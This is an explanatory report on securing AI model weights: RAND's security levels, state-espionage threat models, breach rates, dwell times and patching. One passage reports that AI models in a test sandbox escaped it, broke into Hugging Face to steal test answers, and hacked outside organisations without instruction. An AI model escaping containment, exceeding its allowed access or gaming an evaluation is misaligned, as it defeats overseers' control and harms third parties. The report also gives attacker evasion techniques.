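# Planning AI model weight security on the assumption that theft eventually succeeds

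## What model weights are, and why planners assume they will be stolen

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and a very large set of weights, which determine what those operations output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights over months, across thousands of chips, until the outputs become useful. The result is a file that contains most of what the developer paid for, and anyone who has it and suitable hardware can run the model.

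Weight security means keeping that file from people who have no right to it. It matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, because a model that can find software flaws for a paying customer can do so just as readily for a hostile government. Most of the effort goes into preventing theft, but some planners assume that a capable state will eventually get a copy. They ask what a developer or a government can still achieve by delaying the theft, detecting it, or making the stolen copy less useful.

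### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, sets out the economics of stealing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, which paid for computing time, data and engineering improvements. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information that many employees have to know, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The largest models need a rack of expensive chips, so a hobbyist could not run one at home, but a government or a well-funded company could.

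Ordinary customers don't have access to the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, log it, or close the account. The developer loses those controls when someone else has a copy of the weights. Some developers publish their weights deliberately. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that users can run these open-weight models on their own or rented machines without sharing any data with the developer, which also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. A thief gains the same privacy and can retrain the stolen model to remove any refusals the developer built in.

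The owner also cannot recover stolen weights in any useful sense, because even a thief who handed over a disk could not prove that no other copy existed. The owner may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original where it was. Stolen weights keep working, because the owner cannot disable them the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company resets a stolen password.

According to RAND, by mid-2024 developers had permanently lost control of a leading model once, or twice by a looser count. The first was LLaMA in 2023. Meta had given it to approved researchers, and somebody posted it for download within about a week. The second was a Mistral model in early 2024. The French company's chief executive blamed that leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a skilled hacker. Mistral has also deliberately published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing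 protocol that, as NTIA noted, is designed to prevent any one party from controlling it. Once a file circulates that way, its developer has nobody to ask to remove it.

Having the weights in a single file also helps the defender. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the research ideas behind models, which are scattered across code, documents and people's heads and which an employee can give away in a short conversation. By contrast, nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights, and a developer can keep them in a few known places, restrict the ways of reading them, and watch for very large transfers. Most measures that delay or detect a theft depend on these advantages.

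### Attackers and security levels

To find out what protection would take, RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to reach the weights or get closer to them, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, defeating access controls, or avoiding those controls by finding a forgotten, badly guarded copy. Others involve physical entry, compromised suppliers or eavesdropping on equipment. An intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail people with access, or plant its own agents as job applicants. The list even includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND included a vector only if there was evidence for it, usually a documented real-world use, though for some it accepted the testimony of several experts that unpublished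 cases exist.

One category is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs no access to the weights, so even perfect weight security would not prevent it.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and asked the experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts rated eight of the vectors as probably infeasible for the three lower classes and probably feasible for one or both of the upper two. A developer could therefore stop every criminal attack and still have eight weaknesses that those attacks never tested. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes, and each includes everything in the level below.

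| Level | Whom the system should stop | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
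| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The last two rows differ in priority as much as in skill. In RAND's definitions, the leading cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. RAND also words its description of SL5 more cautiously. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology, and a separate effort has since begun to turn it into a standard that builders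 can follow.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The argument for assuming theft rests on these upper levels, where the scale mostly summarises divided expert judgement.

### Where the developers stand

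On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has researched the two developers' practices, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputes the characterisation and reportedly says that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

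That complaint about precision is fair, since an outsider can miss a defence that the company keeps quiet about, and can equally miss a weakness. But it does little to weaken the main conclusion, which Anthropic had already conceded in its own risk report in August. According to a security writer's digest of that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections are meant to hold against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The scope explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, and nation-state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. A state team that relied on known techniques would seem to fall inside the scope, so the boundary depends on the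 method of attack as well as the attacker.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities. Until May 2025, its security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them, according to the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026).

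Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. The digest gives three reasons: the company keeps adding computing capacity from providers of uneven security maturity, model capability improves faster than defences do, and the incentive to steal grows. The incentive grows because stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get at a model's abilities through ordinary access, which makes stealing the weights relatively more appealing. The report lists ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth, and attaches caveats to six of them. The public version redacts the caveats and does not identify the six.

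Other developers have made similar promises. The evaluation group METR compared published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every one commits its developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale and recommended roughly SL4 protection for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 used its own tiers and, for models in the highest one, called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. These requirements are for future models and don't show what security an attacker would face today.

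The companies' spending on counter-espionage nevertheless suggests that they take the state threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI hiring from the CIA and walling off parts of its offices, and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so.

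### Assumed breach and the arithmetic of time

Ordinary cybersecurity adopted a similar premise years earlier. Organisations used to rely on a firewall to keep strangers out, and they broadly trusted anyone inside it. Intrusions that went unnoticed for months discredited this approach. In 2010 Debora Plunkett, then head of the defensive arm of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a Washington audience that the agency built its systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in. Security teams now call this "assume breach". In practice it means dividing a network into compartments so that one stolen password opens only one of them, giving each person the least access their job needs, recording everything, and rehearsing the response to a breach. The US standards agency NIST included the idea in its 2020 guidance on "zero trust" architecture, which advises organisations to treat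 an attacker as already present on the network. RAND requires some degree of zero trust at every level from SL1 to SL4, and says of SL3 that "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities".

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, had already given the thought a numerical form in *Time Based Security* (1999). Let P be the time for which a protection holds an attacker off, D the time the defender takes to detect the attack, and R the time to respond and stop it. The protection works only if

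P > D + R.

Safe makers reason the same way. A safe with a thirty-minute rating resists a skilled burglar with tools for thirty minutes. That is enough if an alarm sounds at once and a guard is ten minutes away, but not if the burglar has a long weekend and nobody is monitoring the alarm. Schwartau's inequality replaces the vague question of whether a system is secure with three quantities that a defender can measure and try to improve. It also shows that a stronger lock and a faster alarm are partial substitutes.

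When P is zero, the exposure time is D + R. In most kinds of intrusion, damage accumulates over that time. Ransomware spreads from machine to machine, a fraudster drains one account after another, and a spy reads each day's new mail. A defender who finds the intruder in the second week has lost only two weeks' worth, so earlier detection limits the damage even when it isn't immediate. Much of the appeal of assume-breach doctrine is that defenders who accept that an intruder will get in can still reduce the harm.

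The doctrine fits weights less well, because almost all of the loss occurs when the last part of the file reaches the thief. A response after that moment cannot restore secrecy, whether it comes an hour or a year later. The relevant P runs from the intruder's first detectable act to the end of the copying. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and under half an hour at ten. Unless the intruder did something detectable before copying began, D and R together must fit within the copying time.

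The defender can reduce this problem by deliberately lengthening P, since the owner of a data centre decides how fast data may leave it. Even when detection comes too late to keep the weights secret, a developer that knows of a theft can warn its government, close the route before the next model is stolen the same way, and stop making plans that depend on a lead it no longer has.

### The case for assuming theft

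Planners assume that theft will eventually succeed because there are many routes to the weights, an attacker needs only one of them to work, and a state can keep trying. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Excellent software security, for example, does not help if an engineer takes a bribe. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that one succeeds. If, purely for illustration, each serious attempt independently has a one in twenty chance of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt.

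States can also afford repeated attacks. People often measure security by the price of an attack, such as half a million dollars for a flaw in a web browser. RAND considers this misleading for governments, which already own a stock of such tools and reuse them, so each additional operation costs far less than that price suggests. The F-35 fighter, the example used in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, offers some historical support. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone and had every reason to guard it, but lost many of the designs to China.

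A fighter programme's secrets are spread across many firms. Model weights are a single file, but their security also depends on other firms, because AI developers run their models largely on other companies' machines. A critical essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that weights are at most as secure as the computing providers that host them. This is true for any developer that rents its data centres. The essay also alleges that Anthropic was in breach of its policy, but whether it was depends on how one reads the policy.

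The illustrative arithmetic overstates the attacker's chances in some respects. It treats attempts as independent, but a failed attempt that the defender notices may close the route for the next ten. Top-priority operations are also rare by definition, and a state that makes only two or three a year must choose its targets. Nearly any secret gets out eventually, and a model that leaks after everyone has something better is no great loss. The claim that matters is therefore that theft is likely while the model is still worth stealing. Testing it requires data on intrusions and numerical estimates of how long secrecy lasts. The reviews and Anthropic's own admissions describe thefts that present defences could not reliably stop, but contain little about how often anyone tries.

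### Two objections

Critics can fairly worry that the assumption excuses weak security. If the weights will leak anyway, a company has a reason not to pay for protecting them, and the savings would be large. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that, according to Rosen, better protection would involve isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach, all of which could slow model development. A firm racing its competitors therefore has a strong motive to conclude that such measures are futile. It is honest to say that no developer meets the bar, but saying so can also lead people to stop expecting any developer to meet it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues instead that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

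The danger is real, but planners can avoid it by keeping in mind what the assumption is for. In ordinary cybersecurity, assuming a breach has been a reason to add compartments, monitoring and drills. The same reasoning applies to weights, with even more emphasis on delay. If a model loses much of its value to a thief within a year or two of its release, a measure that postpones the theft by six months prevents a good part of the harm, even if it is certain to fail eventually. The assumption does mislead planners who treat prevention and preparation as rivals and move money from the first to the second. The evidence does not support that shift. A developer at SL3 that let its defences slip to SL2 would gain nothing against states and would let criminals in.

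The other objection is that "theft" covers events with very different consequences. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model has strong reasons to keep quiet, because publicity would alert the victim and sharing the file would give away the advantage. A criminal group would want to sell access or use the model for fraud and extortion. A public leak gives the model to everyone at once, including people whom no government can deter or bargain with. The current ratings support an assumption about theft by intelligence services. At or near SL3, the defences should stop most criminals. Planners who write as though one state's success meant universal access ignore this distinction, on which much of the remaining benefit depends.

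This objection seems right, and it leads to the narrower assumption that one or a few highly capable states will obtain the weights, while others can still be kept out. With fewer thieves, there are fewer ways for the model to cause harm, and the victim's government can warn, pressure or negotiate with a short list of known parties. Under this assumption, protection at SL3 and SL4 also has a clear purpose even if SL5 is out of reach.

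A quiet theft can still lead to a public leak later. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools that the agency had meant to keep to itself. Within weeks, the WannaCry ransomware was using one of them to spread, and RAND estimates that it hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A state that steals weights becomes another organisation that has to guard them, on a network the original developer cannot inspect or improve.

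## How often capable attackers break in

Nobody publishes the rate at which states break into AI developers. Planners have to rely on statistics from ordinary companies, tests in which government teams imitate state hackers, and the few intrusions that technology firms have admitted. All of these measure break-ins, which are only the first step in stealing weights. An intruder who can read an engineer's email may still have to get past several other defenses to reach them.

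### Rates from the public record

The broadest figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 security incidents. An incident is any event that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information and later appeared in a disclosure, lawsuit, company filing or similar record. Cyentia estimates that a typical organisation had a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in 2024, up from 2.5% in 2008. If incidents occur independently, an annual probability p corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − p) incidents a year, so 9.3% corresponds to 0.098, or about one a decade.

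Cyentia estimates that companies with revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion, probably the closest match for the biggest AI developers, have 2.49 times the median organisation's chance of an incident. Multiplying the 9.3% figure by 2.49 gives about 23% a year. An earlier edition put the chance at roughly 50% for the 250 largest US firms, as Claims Journal (2020) reported, so estimates for a very large firm can differ by a factor of two.

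Most of these incidents are crimes or accidents, so a planner worried about states needs to know what share involve spying. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives that share for each industry. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Verizon counts only victims, so its shares don't measure how likely a firm is to be breached. Multiplying them by Cyentia's probabilities gives a crude annual chance of a visible espionage breach.

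| Sector | Chance of an incident in a year (Cyentia) | Share of breaches with an espionage motive (Verizon) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 10.9% | 33% | 3.6% |
| Utilities | 4.5% | 71% | 3.2% |
| Manufacturing | 11.2% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Retail | 7.3% | 19% | 1.4% |
| Information | 8.4% | 16% | 1.3% |
| Finance | 6.8% | 3% | 0.2% |

The information sector includes software publishers, telecoms and media. Multiplying its espionage share by the 23% estimate for a very large firm, instead of by the sector average, raises the result to 3.7%. An AI developer could also count as a professional services firm, which is a category that includes scientific research. The espionage share there was 5%, which would lower the result to about 1.2%.

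These products are rough, partly because the two datasets use different definitions. The espionage shares also depend heavily on which cases reach Verizon. Espionage accounted for 36% of breaches in Asia and the Pacific but only 3% in North America, probably because the North American sample includes so many criminal cases, rather than because foreign intelligence services care so little about American companies. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and on publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns this year, and one large campaign can shift a sector's share.

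Cyentia's probabilities are biased upward because they leave out firms that have never had a public incident. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so Cyentia divides by the number that have ever appeared in its incident database. It chose this method because it gives a more cautious estimate.

### What happens when testers attack

Red-team exercises, in which authorised testers imitate real attackers, give a rough measure of how often determined attackers fail, because they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Statistics on victims cannot show this failure rate.

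In early 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA began an unannounced test of a large civilian federal agency. According to CISA (2024), the team got into one part of the network through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server, and into another by sending phishing emails to staff who dealt with the public. On an open file share it found a former employee's list of passwords. Two of them were for powerful accounts and had not been changed in over eight years. The team eventually took over the servers that control who can log in to what, and it used the agency's trusted connections to enter other government organisations.

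A bug caused one of the team's tools to send out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. The defenders still had not noticed the operation when CISA told the agency's security centre about it five months in, SecurityWeek reported. A second team took over a central login server at a critical infrastructure organisation in a test that CISA (2024) described that November.

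The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, judges whether new military systems are "survivable", meaning able to keep working under attack, including cyberattack. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six of the 12 systems assessed passed, two passed in part and four failed. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the shortfalls. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems had passed. The assessments also cover physical and electronic attack, so these figures don't measure break-ins alone. In its review of 2022, DOT&E wrote that advanced attackers and the Pentagon's own red teams "readily evaded" network perimeter defences.

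An AI company with good engineers should do better than an agency with eight-year-old passwords. Testers also have an advantage over spies because they face no penalty if caught. But CISA's team didn't need secret flaws, and a state can use those along with more people and time. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for 2019 described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the states they were supposed to imitate. In another year's review, DOT&E found that its teams were having more trouble getting in and staying in, but judged that defences were not improving faster than likely adversaries were. The tests therefore support a high chance of success per serious attempt against an ordinary large organisation, but they don't show how much lower that chance is against a well-defended one.

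### Intrusions at technology firms

Some of the best-resourced technology companies have lost secrets to states. Microsoft did so twice within a year. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft's systems used to verify users' identities. The group used it to forge logins and read mail at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department was first to notice the intrusion, through an alert its staff had written to detect unusual mailbox access. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated, called the intrusion preventable and found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

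The second intrusion began in November 2023, when hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts and got into an old test account. The account had no second login step, and it gave them access to a forgotten test application with broad rights in Microsoft's corporate network. They used it to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion in January 2024. By March it had found that the hackers were using what they had read to reach some of its source code.

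F5 sells equipment that manages and protects traffic at the edge of large corporate networks. In October 2025 it disclosed that a state group had kept long-term access to its systems and had taken part of its main product's source code, along with notes on flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The company had learned of the intrusion in August but did not explain how. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had entered through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet. Attackers can also use the stolen notes to target F5's customers, so one theft can raise the break-in rate elsewhere.

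OpenAI's breach was less serious and probably did not involve a state. Early in 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024.

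These four cases were chosen because the attackers succeeded, so they cannot show how often such attacks succeed. They do show that a company's overall security budget is a poor guide to how well its weakest account is protected. Their comparison with weight theft is limited, because a thief can copy a key, a mailbox or even a large body of source code without much outgoing traffic.

### Correcting for what nobody sees

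The OpenAI breach entered public statistics only because of a leak, more than a year after it happened. Espionage is especially likely to be missing from these statistics because spies try to leave no sign, whereas ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims. Even when a firm discovers espionage, it may not have to report it, because disclosure laws mostly cover personal data and events that matter to investors. Cyentia acknowledges that its data under-represent incidents that have no immediate visible effect or that firms aren't legally required to report.

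The correction can be written as

visible rate = true rate × share detected × share disclosed.

If victims eventually detect half of all espionage breaches and a third of those become public, only one in six is visible, and a visible rate of 3.7% a year implies a true rate of about 22%. Both fractions are invented, and nobody has measured them for espionage. We can't estimate the share detected from published dwell times, which record how long intruders went unnoticed, because they include only intruders who were eventually found.

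Samples of investigated victims err in the other direction because they include only companies that were hacked, so treating them as typical would overstate how often break-ins happen. Technology firms made up 17% of the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025, more than any other kind of victim (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). That share reflects both whom attackers target and who can afford Mandiant.

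For a leading AI developer, the selection effects work in opposite directions and probably don't cancel. The visible rate of espionage at large firms is somewhere between 1% and 4% a year, but most of those firms hold nothing a foreign government would treat as a top priority, and a frontier developer does. Its true rate of break-ins is very likely above that range, though the published data don't show by how much.

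### Why patching cannot bring the rate to zero

A company that fixed every known flaw on the day a patch appeared would still be open to zero-days, which have no patch yet. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of holding a working zero-day for any one product, and a company exposes ten such products to the internet. If the chances are independent, the state can get through at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Faster patching can't bring the risk of an initial break-in below this level, but the company can lower it by exposing fewer products, and it can put further barriers behind them.

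Capable attackers could once rely on most of their exploits staying secret for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, most of them from a private group's stockpile. On average, 6.9 years passed between the discovery of a flaw and its disclosure. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. A government with a hundred exploits could expect about 94 of them to remain secret a year later, so it had little reason to use them quickly.

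Attackers now exploit flaws much more quickly. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released. Kutscher links this to espionage groups that target routers and remote-access gateways, where standard security monitoring does not run. A few flaws exploited for months before a patch would pull the mean down sharply. The mean also covers only flaws that someone exploited, a small minority of those discovered.

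Organisations then take weeks to install the patch everywhere. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations fixed flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them. In a separate dataset of over a billion records, 60% to 70% of these flaws were still open a week after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025, however mature the organisation. Verizon's analysts suggested that organisations may not be able to patch much faster in practice.

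Spies seem to benefit from this more than criminals do. In the previous year's Verizon data, about 70% of espionage breaches began with an exploited flaw, compared with 20% of all breaches (DomainTools, 2025).

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Through 2025, AI mostly made familiar attacks easier. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had caught between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of the observed uses involved techniques rare in known malware, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risks. Mandiant likewise did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Anthropic's sample has a gap, however, because a competent intelligence service would have good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no company could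 watch it.

By July 2026 this evidence was out of date, because software could carry out, without human direction, much of the work that once required a skilled team. To test the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, OpenAI removed their usual guardrails and ran them in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that they also hacked other companies, and that nobody had told them to do any of it.

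The incidents are also evidence of how well the developers' own boundaries hold. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, while OpenAI took several days to realise that its models had escaped. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had been breaking into outside organisations since April. By September it had counted four such cases, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* it blamed a misconfiguration that had left supposedly simulated tests connected to the internet. No one has reported that weights left through these gaps, and a developer should guard its weights more closely than a test machine. But two leading developers each had an unnoticed route from a sealed environment to the internet, which is what a thief needs to get weights out.

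Defenders can use the same models, and they sometimes have better access than attackers. A software maker can search its own source code before release, while an attacker often has only the finished product. A frontier developer can also run its newest model on its own systems before any outsider has access to it. If many defenders search at once, they will find flaws that states have been hoarding. If the share of a stockpile that others discover each year rose from 5.7% to 50%, about six of a hundred exploits would remain after four years, instead of 79.

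That benefit comes only when somebody installs the fix, and the patching data suggest that attackers have the advantage. An attacker can use a new flaw the same day, while a defender has to wait for the supplier's patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. In Verizon's large dataset, detected instances of known-exploited flaws had already grown from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025, with roughly the same number of organisations in the last two years. Faster discovery adds to the flaws waiting to be patched. The Center for AI Safety, which favours slowing AI development, expects that it will take years to strengthen computer security enough to contain AI reliably.

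Attackers will most likely gain ground over the next few years, and the balance afterwards will probably depend on whether AI can install fixes as quickly as it finds flaws. Old routers, unsupported software and suppliers who patch slowly will delay any improvement. A developer that controls most of its own software could see that improvement sooner than its hosting companies do. The improvement may hardly matter for weights that exist today, because a model that loses most of its value within a year or two will spend its whole useful life in the period when attackers are gaining ground.

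## How long intruders stay unnoticed

A thief gains little from a break-in if the defender removes them the same day. State spies usually go unnoticed for months after they first get in, a period called dwell time. This gives them time to find the weights, learn who can read them and choose when to copy them.

### Two weeks for most intruders, four months for spies

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, which has published statistics on its own investigations since 2010. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, or time an intruder was present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but for cyber espionage it was 122 days.

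The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs and earn money for the regime. Their employers give them accounts and passwords, so they hardly need to break in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) found that most of them simply did the work, which helps explain why they went unnoticed. But in several cases in late 2024, they stole proprietary data and threatened to publish it after losing the job. AI developers have to expect both kinds of intruder, since Anthropic has already reported job applicants with false identities.

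Victims found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders such as the police or a security company reported 34%, and the attackers revealed the remaining 14%, typically with a ransom note. According to Kutscher, the median time an intrusion went unnoticed was nine days when the victim found it, 26 when an outsider reported it and seven when the attacker revealed it. Spies don't send ransom notes, so a developer has to detect them itself or rely on an outsider to do so.

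The espionage figure comes from a fairly small sample. Mandiant encountered 288 attacking groups in 2025 and classed 16% of them, or about 46, as espionage groups.

### Why the overall median fell

Mandiant's overall median for how long intruders stay unnoticed fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015 and 14 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a change in the mix of attackers. Suppose spies go unnoticed for four months at each of ten firms, so the median is four months. If the sample also includes eleven ransomware victims whose attackers announce themselves within a week, the median for all 21 firms drops to a week or less, even though no firm has found a spy any sooner.

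Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid. Ransomware made up 21% of Mandiant's cases in 2024. The attackers announced about half of those intrusions themselves, and the median case lasted six days. In 2025 ransomware's share fell to 13%, espionage groups doubled their share of the attackers Mandiant saw, and the median across all cases rose. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers.

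But ransomware can't explain the whole decline. Among the 2025 cases that did not involve it, victims learned of about 59% within 30 days, so the median for those cases was also under a month. Some of them involved other kinds of extortion, in which the attacker also contacts the victim. Defenders have improved as well. In 2011, they found only 6% of intrusions themselves. For the intrusions they did find, the median time to detection fell from 56 days in 2015 to nine in 2025. The share of all intrusions lasting more than a year also fell, from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025.

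Despite this progress, the overall median is a poor guide to how long a foreign intelligence service would stay unnoticed. A better starting point for planning against one is 122 days, though the most persistent groups have stayed much longer.

### The longest stays

BRICKSTORM is malware that gives its operators a hidden way back into a network. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, attributed its use to suspected Chinese groups that had gone undetected for 393 days on average. The victims included US law firms, technology companies and online software providers.

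The groups installed BRICKSTORM on network equipment and on the servers that manage virtual machines, where standard monitoring software usually can't run. They then moved between systems using legitimate usernames and passwords. In multiple cases they logged in to a victim's internal code store through its ordinary web page and downloaded whole repositories. To read files on well-guarded servers, they cloned a server's virtual machine and read the clone's disk without switching the clone on, so its security software never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders made such a clone and deleted it within half an hour.

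A Chinese group called APT1 had stayed nearly as long more than a decade earlier. Mandiant (2013) linked it to thefts from at least 141 organisations. APT1 kept its access for an average of 356 days and a maximum of 1,764 days (four years and ten months), according to the findings reproduced in Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim over ten months, or about 21 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte weights file would take roughly three months.

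Between those two investigations, the overall median time that intruders stayed unnoticed fell from more than 200 days to 14, but the averages for the two campaigns hardly differ. The comparison is rough because researchers tend to write about unusually persistent campaigns. Still, it provides no evidence that defenders now detect the most patient state groups any sooner.

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, may have had the longest stay on public record. In February 2024, CISA and other US agencies said it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure such as power and water in a future crisis. A group with that aim can stay almost inactive for years, but a group stealing weights eventually has to move a very large file.

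### From dwell time to a daily chance of discovery

To compare dwell time with the other steps of a theft, a planner can turn it into a rate. The simplest assumption is that an intruder who is still undetected faces the same detection rate, λ, every day. The probability of remaining undetected for t days is then

e^(−λt).

If the daily detection rate λ is constant, a published median dwell time gives λ = ln 2 / median, because half the intruders are still undetected at that point. A published mean gives λ = 1 / mean. The espionage median of 122 days implies a detection rate of about 0.57% a day, and BRICKSTORM's mean of 393 days implies about 0.25%.

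| Basis for the rate | Detection rate per day | Undetected after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2025 cases, median 14 days | 4.95% | 23% | 1% | Almost none |
| Espionage cases, median 122 days | 0.57% | 84% | 60% | 13% |
| BRICKSTORM, mean 393 days | 0.25% | 93% | 80% | 40% |

The conversion also makes the two espionage figures comparable. At a constant rate of detection, a mean of 393 days corresponds to a median of 272, so BRICKSTORM's operators went unnoticed for a little over twice as long as the typical spy, not three times as long.

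Mandiant's data show that, for intruders in general, the detection rate falls the longer they stay. If the rate were constant, a 14-day median would leave about one intruder in 70 million undetected after a year, but 6% of the 2025 cases lasted longer than that. The spread of dwell times that Kutscher reports implies a daily detection rate of about 7.7% in the first week, 1.8% for the rest of the first month, 0.8% from then until six months, 0.4% from six months to a year, and 0.2% after that. The main reason is probably that defenders catch careless intruders early, so most of those who remain are careful.

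An individual spy's chance of being detected isn't constant either, because spies can go quiet when the risk rises. Yoder and colleagues recovered a copy of BRICKSTORM that was set to stay silent until a date months away. Its operators installed it after the victim began investigating, so they were evidently monitoring the investigation. An intruder like this is easier to catch during a day of heavy activity than during a month of waiting.

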